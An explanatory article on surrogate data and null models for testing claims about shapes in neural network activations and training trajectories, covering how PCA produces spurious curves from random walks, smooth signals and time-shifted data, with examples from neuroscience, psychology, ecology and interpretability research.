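# Surrogate data and null models for claims about the geometry of neural network activations

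## What a null model is and why shuffling is often the wrong one

An artificial neural network processes an input, such as a sentence or an image, through successive layers of simple computing units. Each unit produces a number, and these numbers are the network's activations for that input. Researchers can treat the activations of a thousand-unit layer as the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional space, so that many inputs give a cloud of points. Those who study activation geometry look for shapes in these clouds, such as circles, helices, rotating trajectories and simplices (the triangle and its higher-dimensional relatives). Neuroscientists look for the same kinds of shapes in recordings from many neurons at once.

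A circle in a network's activations may reflect how the network represents something cyclic, or it may result only from the smoothness of the signals or the method used to plot them. To tell these cases apart, researchers compare the real data with surrogate data, which are artificial datasets that keep chosen simple features of the real data and are otherwise random. The null model is the process that generates the surrogate data. It lacks the claimed structure, and choosing it is the hardest part of the comparison.

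### Activations, principal components and autocorrelation

Running n inputs through a layer of d units gives a matrix X of activations, with one row per input and one column per unit. Often there are also measurements at successive steps, such as each token (piece of text) a language model reads or each millisecond of a neural recording. Researchers may repeat these measurements under several conditions, such as different prompts or different directions in which a monkey reaches. The data then form a three-way array, or tensor, with axes for time (or token), unit and condition. Stacking the conditions on top of one another turns the tensor back into a matrix, but the rows within each condition are successive moments of one process, not independent examples.

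Most claims about shape start from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions along which data vary most. The analyst subtracts the mean from each column of X, then computes the covariance matrix C = XᵀX/(n − 1), which has the variance of each unit on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of units elsewhere. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C scales without turning. Each component's eigenvalue is the variance of the data along it, and the components are ordered from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Dividing an eigenvalue by the sum of all eigenvalues gives the share of variance that the component explains. A data point's coordinate along a component is called its score. For example, if two units each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, the first component points along their sum, has eigenvalue 1.8,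 and explains 90% of the variance. The second points along their difference and explains the other 10%.

PCA returns an ordered list of components for any dataset, even pure noise, and forces the scores along different components to be uncorrelated. If the points in a plot of the first two scores lie along a single line, that line must bend, because a straight line would make the scores correlated or one of them constant. Some curvature in PCA plots therefore results from PCA itself.

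Temporal autocorrelation is the similarity of a signal to itself a few steps later, whether the steps are milliseconds, tokens or training updates. For a signal with its mean removed, the autocorrelation at lag τ is the average product of values τ steps apart, divided by the variance. In a smooth signal, neighbouring values differ little compared with the overall spread, so the autocorrelation at lag 1 is close to 1. At 0.99, the typical step is only about 14% of the signal's standard deviation. If the autocorrelation decays exponentially, a thousand such values estimate the mean about as precisely as five or six independent ones would. Smooth data therefore hold much less information than their size suggests, and they drift in long arcs that are easy to mistake for meaningful structure.

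### The surrogate test, step by step

*Testing for nonlinearity in time series* (Theiler, Eubank and colleagues, 1992) gave the method of surrogate data its standard form. It describes the null hypothesis as a potential explanation that the researcher tries to show is inadequate.

1. Choose a test statistic, a single number that measures the claimed structure. For a circle it might be how nearly all points lie at the same distance from their centre.
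2. State which features of the data the null model keeps and which it destroys.
3. Draw m surrogate datasets and compute the statistic on each, with exactly the processing that the real data received.
4. Count the number b of surrogates whose statistic matches or exceeds the real one.
5. Report p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

Suppose a researcher draws 199 surrogates and 3 of them look at least as circular as the real activations. Including the real dataset makes that 4 of 200, so p = 4/200 = 0.02. If the null model is true, the real dataset is one more draw from it, so its circularity is equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks, and the chance that it ranks in the top four is 4/200.

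Using b/m as the p-value, here 3/199 or about 0.015, produces too many false alarms, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) explained in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. The ratio is an unbiased estimate of the probability that a surrogate beats the data, but using it as a p-value ignores the estimate's margin of error. They showed that, averaged over all the datasets a true null could have produced, b takes each value from 0 to m with the same probability, 1/(m + 1). With 20 surrogates and a threshold of 0.05, a researcher who uses b/m will therefore reject a true null in 2 cases out of 21, or 9.5% of the time. Worse, b/m can equal zero, which no correction for multiple testing can fix. With the proper formula, 199 surrogates can never give a p-value below 0.005.

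The formula is exact only if the real data and the surrogates are interchangeable under the null. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives conditions that guarantee this for random permutations, including that the draws differ from one another and from the original order. Phipson and Smyth showed that the formula is slightly conservative when repeats can occur.

Theiler and colleagues mostly used "sigmas" instead, meaning the distance between the real statistic and the surrogates' mean, divided by the surrogates' standard deviation. This needs fewer surrogates, but converting sigmas into a p-value assumes that the statistic follows a bell curve. Schreiber and Schmitz (2000), in *Surrogate time series*, discouraged the practice because many statistics do not follow one, and recommended ranks. With ranks, a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 surrogates if only large values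 count as evidence, and 39 if values at either extreme do. They also warned against tuning the statistic to the data. If a researcher sees a loop in a plot and then devises a score for that loop, the score favors the real data over the surrogates. When several datasets are available, researchers can choose the statistic on one and test it on another.

### From shuffled order to random phases

The simplest surrogate is a shuffle, which keeps every value and scrambles the order. Shuffling suits observations that would be independent if the null were true, as when a geneticist permutes the labels "patient" and "control" among samples. Shuffling a signal in time preserves the distribution of its values but destroys every relation between one moment and the next. Rejecting that null shows that order matters in some way, which is already obvious for a smooth signal. Schreiber and Schmitz therefore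 considered independence an uninteresting null for most time series.

Theiler and colleagues arranged richer nulls in a hierarchy. The first step above the shuffle is the first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1), in which each value is a constant, plus a fixed fraction a of the previous value, plus fresh noise. Its autocorrelation at successive lags is a, a², a³ and so on, which decays without oscillating if a is positive. The next step allows dependence on any number of past values. Its null hypothesis is that the data come from a linear process with Gaussian noise, and such a process is fully described by its mean, variance and autocorrelation.

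Phase randomisation produces surrogates for this null without fitting a model. The Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of sinusoids, each with an amplitude and a phase (its starting point in the cycle). The analyst keeps the amplitudes, replaces the phases with random angles between 0 and 2π, and transforms back. The squared amplitudes form the power spectrum, which determines the autocorrelation, so the surrogate fluctuates on the same timescales as the original. Randomising the phases destroys any coordination among phases at different frequencies, which is needed to produce features such as sharp bursts or a slow rise followed by a sudden fall.

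Theiler and colleagues used the Mackey-Glass equation, a known source of low-dimensional chaos, to show why surrogates are useful. They first sampled it far too finely, so that successive values were nearly equal. The estimated dimension, roughly the number of variables needed to describe the system's state, settled at a low value for both the data and the surrogates, because autocorrelation alone produced the effect. Without the surrogates, a naive reader would have taken the low value as proof of low-dimensional dynamics. The data never differed from the surrogates by more than three sigmas. They then sampled the same equation thirty times more coarsely and excluded pairs of points close together in time. This time the data differed overwhelmingly from the surrogates, which showed that the first analysis had lacked the power to detect the chaos.

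Randomising the phases pushes the values towards a bell curve, whatever their original distribution. Theiler and colleagues therefore proposed an amplitude-adjusted version, which first maps the data onto Gaussian values of the same rank order, randomises the phases, and maps the result back to the original values. For short, strongly correlated series, this flattens the spectrum. *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests*, by Schreiber and Schmitz, showed that the error leads to spurious detections and proposed the iterative amplitude-adjusted Fourier transform (IAAFT) as a remedy. IAAFT starts from a shuffle and alternates between imposing the original Fourier amplitudes while keeping the current phases, and replacing the values with the original ones in the same rank order. Each step slightly disturbs the result of the other, so the procedure repeats until nothing changes.

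*Revisiting algorithms for generating surrogate time series* (2011) found that IAAFT surrogates can have correlated phases, which can hide real nonlinearity. IAAFT, like all Fourier methods, also treats the series as if its end joined its beginning. Schreiber and Schmitz took 1,500 steps of a slowly wandering process whose ends did not meet, and the surrogates were visibly rougher than the original, enough to cause a false rejection. Shortening the series to 1,350 steps, so that its ends matched, fixed the problem. This fix won't work for a trajectory that drifts steadily away from its start, as a network's weights may do in training, because no cut makes its ends match.

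With many units, the analyst must also choose whether to add the same random phases to every unit or different ones to each, and this choice determines what a test of geometry can detect. Using the same phases preserves the relations between units, including the covariance matrix, so PCA finds the same components with the same variances. A statistic such as "variance explained by two components" then cannot distinguish the data from the surrogates. Even a circle survives if one component's score is a cosine and the other's is a sine of the same frequency, because a shared phase shift only moves the starting point along the circle. Using different phases for each unit removes the relations between units, so the test is whether the units vary together more than separate, equally smooth signals would.

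In *Data-driven denoising in spinal cord fMRI with principal component analysis*, Hemmerling, Vigotsky and colleagues (2026) used the second kind of null to decide how many principal components of an fMRI recording to keep. They made IAAFT surrogates for each image point separately and combined them into 500 datasets. They then kept only the components whose eigenvalues exceeded the surrogate average, which left a median of nine. Shuffling would have set a lower threshold, because smooth signals correlate by chance far more strongly than scrambled ones. Tensor maximum entropy extends this reasoning by matching means and covariances across time, units and conditions.

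### A dispute over rhythms in attention

A dispute among psychologists showed how much a conclusion can depend on the null model. In a typical experiment, a flash draws a participant's attention to one side of a screen, and a faint target appears after a variable delay. Researchers plot the detection rate against the delay and look for peaks in the curve's power spectrum. In many studies, they reported peaks at a few cycles per second and concluded that attention samples the world rhythmically. They tested the peaks by shuffling the delays among trials.

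Brookshire (2022) objected that this shuffle destroys all temporal structure, rhythmic or not. For example, an AR(1) process with a = 0.5 has no rhythm, but at its slowest frequencies it has three times the power of its shuffled copies, whose spectrum is flat on average. Removing the slow trend, a standard step, then leaves what looks like a peak. Brookshire instead fitted an AR(1) model to the average time course and drew surrogates from it. He found no significant rhythm in 23 time courses from four public datasets.

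Critics replied in *Towards improved methods for detecting behavioral rhythms* that the argument against shuffling was flawed and that the new test was too insensitive for the experiments it was meant for. The second criticism has merit. Schreiber and Schmitz had noted that a model fitted to the data makes those data a very likely outcome by construction, which biases the test against rejecting the null. In *Detecting behavioural oscillations with increased sensitivity* (eLife), Harris and Beale simulated experiments in which detection rates oscillated. Brookshire's test reached 90% sensitivity only when the detection rate differed by 50 percentage points between the best and worst moments, while published effects are nearer 15 or 20. Harris and Beale's own version fits an AR(1) model to each participant, subtracts the average surrogate spectrum from the real one, and tests across participants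 whether the remainder is positive. It found significant rhythms in all three datasets they could reanalyse, with 5 significant results in 20 tests, compared with the 9 reported in the original papers.

A reviewer of *Detecting behavioural oscillations with increased sensitivity* pointed out that its simulations gave every participant an independent background time course. Real people share patterns that are not rhythms, such as a dip in accuracy just after the flash. If all participants have the same dip, their spectra may depart from AR(1) in the same direction, and the test across participants could wrongly detect an oscillation. The editors' assessment called the paper's evidence "incomplete" for this reason.

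Newer results are mixed. Xu, Badaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust evidence for theta-band rhythmicity in behavior across two dense-sampling datasets*, found rhythms at roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second in samples of 34 and 26 people. They used the participant-level test, so the result depends on how that test treats shared patterns. They also reported that the rhythm was weaker in the second experiment and that an earlier finding of a slower rhythm under harder rules did not recur. For hearing, *Mixed evidence for the rhythmicity of auditory perceptual judgements in humans* calibrated three methods on simulated data until each gave false alarms about 5% of the time. The rhythms it then found in real listeners still differed by task, ear and method.

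Shuffling is a poor null model for detecting rhythms, whether or not the rhythms are real. Rejecting a shuffled null cannot establish an oscillation, because non-rhythmic patterns can also cause the rejection. Researchers still disagree about which of those patterns a better null must preserve.

### Three verdicts on a reported shape

A claim about activation geometry can be wrong because the shape is absent from the data. For example, a loop may appear in a plot but not in a direct measurement on all the points, or on new ones.

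The shape may be present but only as an expected by-product of simpler known features of the data. Real data and surrogates then score equally high. Schreiber and Schmitz built a clean example by cubing the values of an AR(1) process. The resulting series has violent bursts, and so do surrogates with the same distribution and autocorrelation. The bursts are real, and a network could even use such a structure, but they are not evidence of a special mechanism. A high p-value also doesn't prove that no such mechanism exists, as the finely sampled Mackey-Glass data showed.

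If few or no surrogates match the observed shape, the test rules out only the stated null model. The favoured mechanism is still just one candidate among all the processes that the null left out, and the shape may yet turn out to be a by-product of properties that a stricter null would preserve.

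## Random walks that PCA turns into smooth curves, and training runs that resemble them

In a random walk, each position is the previous position plus a random step that does not depend on earlier ones. The walk has no target and no regular oscillation, but PCA can turn it into a smooth curve that seems to have both. This matters for neural networks because the weights during training, like the positions in a walk, are a running sum of small updates. The residual stream of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is also a running sum. It is the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

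Researchers often visualize training by saving the weights at many points and plotting their scores on the first few principal components. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020) recounts that a 2016 paper by Eliana Lorch used this method and found oscillations that were hard to explain. Some of the plots contained Lissajous curves, the shapes made by plotting two sinusoids of different frequency or phase against each other. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) showed that a random walk in many dimensions produces the same curves under PCA.

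### Why the scores are cosines

Suppose a walk starts at the origin and takes n steps in d dimensions:

x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t

The steps ξ_t are independent, with mean zero and an average squared length of 1. The analyst records the n positions, subtracts their mean and runs PCA.

The covariance matrix is d × d, but the scores can also be computed from a smaller n × n matrix G, whose entry in row s and column t is the dot product of the centred positions at times s and t. G has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, apart from a constant factor. Its eigenvectors, suitably scaled, are the scores, so the kth eigenvector gives the walk's shape along component k.

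If d is much larger than n and the steps spread over many directions, any two steps are almost perpendicular and all have nearly the same length. Before centring, the positions at times s and t share only their first min(s, t) steps, so their dot product is close to min(s, t), which depends only on s and t. Two unrelated walks in 10,000 dimensions therefore give almost the same PCA plot.

Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, found that the centred G has a very simple inverse (strictly a pseudo-inverse, because centring removes one dimension). Applied to a sequence u_1, …, u_n, it gives 2u_t − u_{t−1} − u_{t+1} at each point, with the first and last values repeated beyond the ends. An eigenvector must therefore be a sequence for which this expression is a fixed multiple of u_t. Cosines have that property:

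u_t = cos(kπ(t − ½)/n), for k = 1, 2, …, n − 1

The identity cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2 cos a cos b shows that the multiple is 2 − 2cos(kπ/n), and the shift of half a step satisfies the condition at the ends. The eigenvalue of G is the reciprocal:

λ_k = 1/(2 − 2cos(kπ/n)) ≈ n²/(π²k²), for k much smaller than n

The eigenvalues sum to (n² − 1)/6. For a long walk, component k therefore explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 60.8% for the first, 15.2% for the second and 6.8% for the third. Score k scales with the square root of its eigenvalue, so it is proportional to cos(kπt/n)/k.

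The curves are smooth because each principal component is a weighted sum of thousands of the walk's coordinates. Each coordinate is jagged, but their independent jitters largely cancel in the sum. The slow variation remains, and it accounts for most of the variance of a running sum such as a random walk.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved the cosine result differently, by approximating the matrices with circulant ones, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. They then simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the scores were almost indistinguishable from the predicted cosines. When they used randomly correlated steps in 1,000 dimensions, which tend to be larger in some directions than in others, the plots were noisier but had the same shapes.

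### Parabolas and loops

Write θ for πt/n, which grows from 0 to π during the walk. The first score is then A cos θ and the second is (A/2) cos 2θ, where A sets the scale. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second score y against the first score x gives a parabola:

y = x²/A − A/2

The path runs from one end of the parabola to the other and turns at the halfway point. Someone unaware of the effect might conclude that one property of the system changed steadily while another fell until the middle and then recovered. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so the parabola may appear upside down.

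Other pairs of components give other Lissajous curves. Plotting the third score against the first gives an S-shaped cubic, because cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ. Plotting the third against the second gives a curve that crosses itself and encloses a loop, so the walk seems to return to an earlier position. The two positions that coincide at the crossing occur one sixth and five sixths of the way through the walk. In the full space, the squared distance between two positions is about equal to the number of steps between them, so these two are about 82% as far apart as the walk's start and end. Measuring this distance directly would show that the loop exists only in the projection.

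### Few components, many dimensions

The first two components of a long random walk explain 76% of its variance and the first twelve explain 95%, even if the walk moves equally in 10,000 dimensions. So when a few components explain most of the variance, that is not evidence that only a few directions matter. The effect also occurs with fewer dimensions. In Moore and Ahmed's simulations, the first component explained about 61% of the variance on average for walks of various lengths and dimensions, although the share varied more between individual walks when there were few dimensions.

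Moore and Ahmed studied the problem because of a two-dimensional map of H3N2 influenza strains, on which distances matched how differently antibodies reacted to the strains. Adding dimensions did not improve the map's predictions for pairs left out of the fit, which could suggest that the virus evolves in very few dimensions. But Moore and Ahmed got the same result with artificial strains from a random walk in 100 dimensions. They then tested the real strains against the rule that squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, which random walks follow closely only in many dimensions. The real strains followed it so well that a random walk in fewer than ten dimensions was unlikely to have produced them.

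They also proposed a check that applies to networks. The analyst computes the principal components from the first half of a path and measures how much the second half varies along them. If the first component only reflects where the walk happened to drift, the second half will not vary more along it than along the others. In one simulation, the steps had 100 times as much variance in 14 dimensions as in the other 86. Ordinary PCA showed one dominant component, but the check, applied to short pieces of the second half, revealed all 14.

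Economists have met the same effect when looking for "factors", hidden influences that many economic series share. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, showed that a few components account for nearly all the variation in a large set of drifting series that share no factors. Standard criteria for counting factors then wrongly indicate that a few exist. In a simulation in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026), three components seemed to explain 38% of the variance in 100 unrelated series over 100 observations, even though only some of the series drifted.

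Onatski and Wang advised researchers always to repeat the analysis on the differences between successive values. For a random walk, these differences are the independent steps, and no component dominates. But this check misses a constant drift in one direction, because PCA subtracts the mean step, which contains the drift.

### Walks pulled back to a centre

Training is not a free walk, because the gradient pulls the weights towards values with a lower loss (the error that training reduces). The simplest model of such a pull is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, here in discrete steps:

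x_t = (1 − α)x_{t−1} + ξ_t

Each coordinate follows an AR(1) model with no constant term and coefficient a = 1 − α. At α = 0 this is an ordinary random walk, and at α = 1 the positions are independent draws.

The pull is proportional to the distance from the centre, so it has little effect at first on a walk that starts there. It balances the random steps after roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, at a distance of 1/√(α(2 − α)) step lengths. For α = 0.01, that is about 50 steps and 7 step lengths. The path then wanders over a sphere around the centre, and in many dimensions it almost never returns to the centre.

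The eigenvalues change to approximately

λ_k ≈ 1/(α² + (1 − α)(πk/n)²)

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein print 2πk instead of πk, but only πk agrees with their free-walk result when α is 0. If α is much smaller than 1/n, the first term has little effect and the cosines and parabola remain. If α is larger, the leading eigenvalues become nearly equal, so PCA can't reliably separate the cosines and the plots lose their clean shapes. With 1,000 steps and α = 0.1, the first ten eigenvalues from the formula are within about 10% of one another. In Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's simulations of 1,000 steps, the curves were intact at α = 0.0001, visibly distorted at 0.001 and unrecognisable at 0.1.

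Real loss functions pull the weights strongly in steep directions and weakly in nearly flat ones. The weights soon settle in the steep directions but keep wandering in the flat ones, which accumulate more variance and dominate the PCA. A few flat directions are enough for the parabola to reappear. Onatski and Wang (2024), in *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots*, found a similar effect in collections of slowly varying series that return to their means at different rates. PCA can also produce waves from smooth signals that don't drift at all.

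### Comparing real training runs with a walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these predictions with the training runs of two models. One was a linear classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. The other was ResNet-50-v2, an image network with about 25 million weights, trained for 150,000 steps on the much larger ImageNet collection. They recorded the weights at every step in stretches at the beginning, middle and end of training. For ResNet, they first projected the weights onto 30,000 random directions to make PCA feasible.

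Early in training, the linear model moved in a more consistent direction than a random walk would. By the middle of training, the variances of its components had flattened and, except for the first, resembled those of an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. ResNet's variances generally matched those of a free random walk, but the first was too large, especially at the end of training. Its plots showed the familiar parabola with the tips turned slightly outward. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein concluded from visual comparison, without a formal test, that the network's path resembled a random walk with drift.

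Even a weak drift can dominate the plot, because it accumulates in proportion to time while random steps partly cancel. Over 1,500 steps, a constant drift of only 3.7% of the typical step length adds as much variance as all the random steps together. The first component then explains about 80% of the variance, and the first two about 88%. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) reports that the first two components explained over 90% of the variance in the training paths of two small classifiers, and infers that later components were much less relevant. Since a mostly random path with a slight drift gives nearly the same figure, the percentage alone does not show that training stayed close to a plane.

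Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, compared paths of optimised input vectors with a random-walk null. They optimised a single input vector until a language model with fixed weights could reproduce the beginning of a text from it. They then added a token to the target and continued from the previous solution. The successive solutions form a path, and the test statistic was the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of its variance. To make the surrogate paths, they kept the lengths of the real jumps between solutions but shuffled their order and gave each jump a random direction.

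| Language model | Components, real paths | Components, random-walk surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 15.3 | 18.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 33.2 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 51.3 |

The random walk explains most of the apparent simplicity in the three smaller models. Llama's 83 components are few for a space of 4,096 dimensions, but about 1.6 times as many as the null gives. This suggests extra structure that spreads the path over more directions, even though a low component count would normally suggest the opposite.

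Tarasov and colleagues used a second null to investigate what that structure might be. They shuffled the order of the real jumps, directions included, and measured whether large jumps tended to follow large ones. This was true in Llama, where the autocorrelation at lag 1 was 0.44, compared with about zero in the surrogates. In the smallest model, the real value was also about zero. They interpreted Llama's pattern as long stays in one region followed by leaps to another. The comparison across models is weaker than the result for Llama itself, because Llama's paths averaged about 1,438 stages and the smallest model's only 38, so the test can detect much weaker patterns in Llama.

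### A sampler mistaken for a biased one

*The purposeful drunkard*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, described how the effect misled researchers who study network internals. Its author and Nina Panickssery had worked on networks trained to do modular addition (clock arithmetic). They ran a sampler that explores the weights around a trained network by combining gradient steps with random noise. The sampler looked unbiased on every large-scale measurement, but the first two principal components of its path traced strange, regular curves. They concluded that the sampler was biased in some hidden directions, and the author warned other researchers. The author later ran PCA on a plain random walk and saw similar shapes.

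The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck results suggest that a noisy sampler pulled towards low loss should produce curves like those in the sampler plots until it settles in the flattest directions. The curves may then show that the sampler has not yet fully explored those directions, but they are not evidence of a bias.

The author had also seen similar plots of activations from layer to layer, which other researchers had interpreted as two behaviours, one that grows with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers before returning to its starting level. The first two cosines have these shapes. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so nearly perpendicular additions of similar size would produce this pattern whatever the layers compute. The sizes may differ in a real network, so a fair surrogate would keep the measured sizes and randomise the directions, as Tarasov and colleagues did for their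 jumps.

A network can be learning even when PCA plots of its training run look like those of a random walk. ResNet reached 71% accuracy on ImageNet while its plots strongly resembled a random walk's. The post *The purposeful drunkard* says that random-walk behaviour in a learning process means that "you're not in fact learning", which goes too far for PCA plots.

One commenter suggested a permutation test that breaks up the correlations in the data and compares the eigenvalues. Shuffling whole time points would not work, because it leaves the covariance matrix and its eigenvalues unchanged. Shuffling each coordinate separately would make even a pure random walk appear to have significant structure. A useful test has to randomise the steps and add them up again.

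### When a turning point marks a stage of development

Another commenter warned against dismissing every such curve. The commenter argued that if a system develops in stages, the first component tends to become a "developmental clock" that measures progress instead of elapsed time. The second component then tends to turn at the midpoint of development, which may be far from the midpoint of training. The commenter had seen this in several systems but had only partly proved it, and advised readers to take it "with a grain of salt".

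Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, had to decide whether a turning point of this kind was real. They trained small transformers on sequences of 16 examples, each pairing eight numbers x with a number y. Within a sequence, y was a fixed weighted sum of the eight numbers plus noise, and the transformer had to infer the weights from earlier examples. During training, each sequence's weights came from a fixed list of M sets of weights, called tasks. A transformer can infer the weights by ridge regression, a general method that also works for new tasks, or by memorising the M tasks and working out which ones fit the examples.

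For intermediate M, from 16 to 128, the loss on new tasks first fell and then rose again. The transformers approached the general method before they specialised. Carroll and colleagues trained 24 transformers with different M and recorded their predictions on the same 512 sequences at 2,203 moments in training. They ran PCA on all the paths together, and the first two components explained 27.5% of the variance. The 76% for a random walk applies to a single path, so it is not a baseline here. In the plot, the paths for intermediate M bent towards the point for ridge regression and then turned towards the memorising solution.

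Carroll and colleagues knew that PCA can bend a path without any such cause. They wrote that a turning point needs support from independent sources, and that they considered theirs meaningful only because it agreed with the loss on new tasks. They also found that models saved at evenly spaced times gave noticeably different curves from models saved at logarithmically spaced times, which are concentrated early in training. PCA gives every saved model equal weight, so densely sampled periods have more influence on the components.

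The case for a real turning point is fairly strong, even without a surrogate test. With few tasks the paths went straight to memorisation, and with many they went straight to ridge regression and stayed there. Smoothness alone doesn't explain why the bend depended on the number of tasks, M, in this way, or why the second component turned when the loss on new tasks was lowest, which for M = 128 was at step 14,700 of 150,000. The loss is enough to establish the detour without PCA. The PCA plot also shows that the transformers' predictions on a familiar task changed course at the same time.

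## Smooth and shifted signals that PCA turns into waves and loops

*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) proved that PCA turns signals into waves if they are smooth, or if they are shifted in time or space between one observation and another. The signals do not have to drift like a random walk. Shinn called the waves phantom oscillations because they appear in the components even if nothing in the data oscillates. Nearly all recordings of brain activity are smooth, shifted or both. Network activations are smooth in the same sense whenever neighbouring inputs, such as successive numbers, produce similar activations.

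### Why smoothness gives sines and cosines

PCA finds patterns over time in a set of many signals of T time steps each, such as the activity of many neurons during a trial. These patterns are the eigenvectors of the T × T matrix K, whose entry in row s and column t is the covariance, across signals, between the values at times s and t.

If no moment is special, the covariance depends only on the separation d between two times, and we can write it as c(d). K then has the same value all along each diagonal, which makes it a Toeplitz matrix. If time also closes into a ring, so that the last step is next to the first, K is circulant. Multiplying a circulant K by a cosine with k cycles around the ring gives

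Σ_d c(d) cos(2πk(t + d)/T) = cos(2πkt/T) · Σ_d c(d) cos(2πkd/T)

where d runs over all T separations around the ring. Expanding the left side also produces a sine term, but it cancels because c(d) = c(−d). K therefore only rescales the cosine, which makes the cosine an eigenvector with eigenvalue

λ_k = Σ_d c(d) cos(2πkd/T)

The same calculation gives the same eigenvalue for the sine with k cycles. The waves therefore come in pairs of equal variance, except for the constant and the wave that changes sign at every time step. Plotting one member of a pair against the other gives a circle, with time t at the angle 2πkt/T.

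The eigenvalue λ_k is also the average power of the signals at that frequency. Smooth signals have most of their power at low frequencies, so the slowest waves come first. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, showed the same link in models of matter on a regular grid. If all grid points are equivalent, the eigenvalues follow from the Fourier transform of the sampled configurations.

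When the time interval does not wrap around, the eigenvectors are only approximately sines and cosines. They no longer come in pairs with equal eigenvalues, and each component has its own frequency. Plotting the first two components against each other then gives an arch instead of a circle.

### One bump at eight positions

Suppose eight sensors stand on a ring and record eight inputs. Input j produces a value of 2 at sensor j, 1 at its two neighbours and 0 everywhere else, so every input is the same bump in a different place. Each sensor's mean is 0.5. After subtracting it, the first row of the covariance matrix is

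(4, 2, −1, −2, −2, −2, −1, 2)/7

The matrix is circulant, so the other rows are shifted copies of this one. Up to their length, the first two principal components are

- component 1: (1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71)
- component 2: (0, 0.71, 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71)

Components 1 and 2 are one cycle of a cosine and one cycle of a sine. Each has an eigenvalue of 1.67 and explains 36.4% of the variance. Components 3 and 4 make two cycles around the ring and explain 12.5% each, and components 5 and 6 make three cycles and explain 1.1% each.

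The eight inputs lie at equal intervals on a circle in a plot of the first two components. The circle correctly shows the order of the positions, but no input contains a wave. A plot of components 3 and 4 is more misleading because it puts opposite inputs on the same point, although they are as far apart as any two inputs in the full space.

The shape of the bump affects only how much variance each pair of waves explains. Konstantin (2012) gave code for an extreme case that holds each of 50 random values for five steps, then makes 1,000 copies of the sequence, each shifted by a random amount with the end wrapping around to the start. Because of this wrapping, the components must again be sines and cosines, apart from sampling error, even though the original sequence was random.

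### Small delays that produce a loop

In real recordings, the shifts are often small differences in timing. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all follow one bell-shaped signal z(t), each with its own strength a_i and a small time shift τ_i. For small shifts,

y_i(t) = a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

Without the shifts, the population's activity would move back and forth along a single line. The shifts produce another principal component, shaped like the derivative z′, which is positive while the signal rises and negative while it falls. Plotting this component against the main one gives a closed loop, so a signal that only rises and falls once can look like a rotation.

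The extra, derivative-like component can be large. If the bump and the shifts are both Gaussian and the recording is long, this component accounts for about 9% of the variance when the standard deviation of the shifts is half that of the bump, and about 20% when the two are equal.

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* reports this pattern in recordings from monkeys that had to remember and compare two vibrations. Among the components related to the monkeys' decisions, the second and third closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. The neurons were recorded in different sessions, and the timing of these decision-related responses varies between sessions, so the paper describes the second and third components as likely artefacts.

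An analyst who suspects that a signal has been shifted can recover it with a method that allows for shifts. *Quasicyclic Principal Component Analysis* (2025) applied ordinary PCA to 100 curves built from shifted pulses, and the first six components revealed little about the pulse. Its own method, which looks for one shape and a family of shifted copies, recovered the pulse accurately.

Shinn (2024) also used examples other than bumps. The code released for the paper's figures simulates 1/f noise, whose power is inversely proportional to frequency, and data on a branching structure. It also analyzes brain scans and recordings from monkeys, including those from a 2002 experiment by Roitman and Shadlen in which monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. For 1/f noise on a ring, the formula for λ_k implies that the pair of components with k cycles has variance proportional to 1/k. The components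 form an orderly series of waves even though each signal is random.

### Horseshoes in ecology, archaeology and politics

Researchers in other fields knew about the arch long before neuroscientists discussed phantom oscillations. Ecologists call it the horseshoe effect, and psychologists call it the Guttman effect. The statistician David Kendall came across it in 1970 while working on seriation, the problem of ordering archaeological finds by age from the features they share.

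Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explained it with a simple model. They used multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from the distances between items. In their model, the items are spread evenly along a line from x = 0 to x = 1, but only short distances are reliable. They therefore replaced each distance d by 1 − e^(−d), which is close to d for near neighbours and grows more slowly for distant pairs. The ends of the line then seem closer together than they are, and the line bends. The first two eigenvectors are approximately

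sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

The sine completes 0.58 of a cycle and the cosine slightly more than one. The sine reaches its extremes shortly before the ends of the line, so the tips of the arch curl inward, unlike those of the parabola from a random walk.

Diaconis and colleagues tested the model on votes in the 2005 US House of Representatives. They measured how often each pair of 401 members disagreed in 669 votes, and the resulting plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party. A model with two separate lines predicts this pattern. Its first eigenvector separates the parties, and the next two, which have equal eigenvalues, order the members within each party. In the data, the second and third eigenvalues were roughly equal, at 0.0076 and 0.0063. The first eigenvalue fit less well, since it was about 17 times the second and the model predicts about 5 times.

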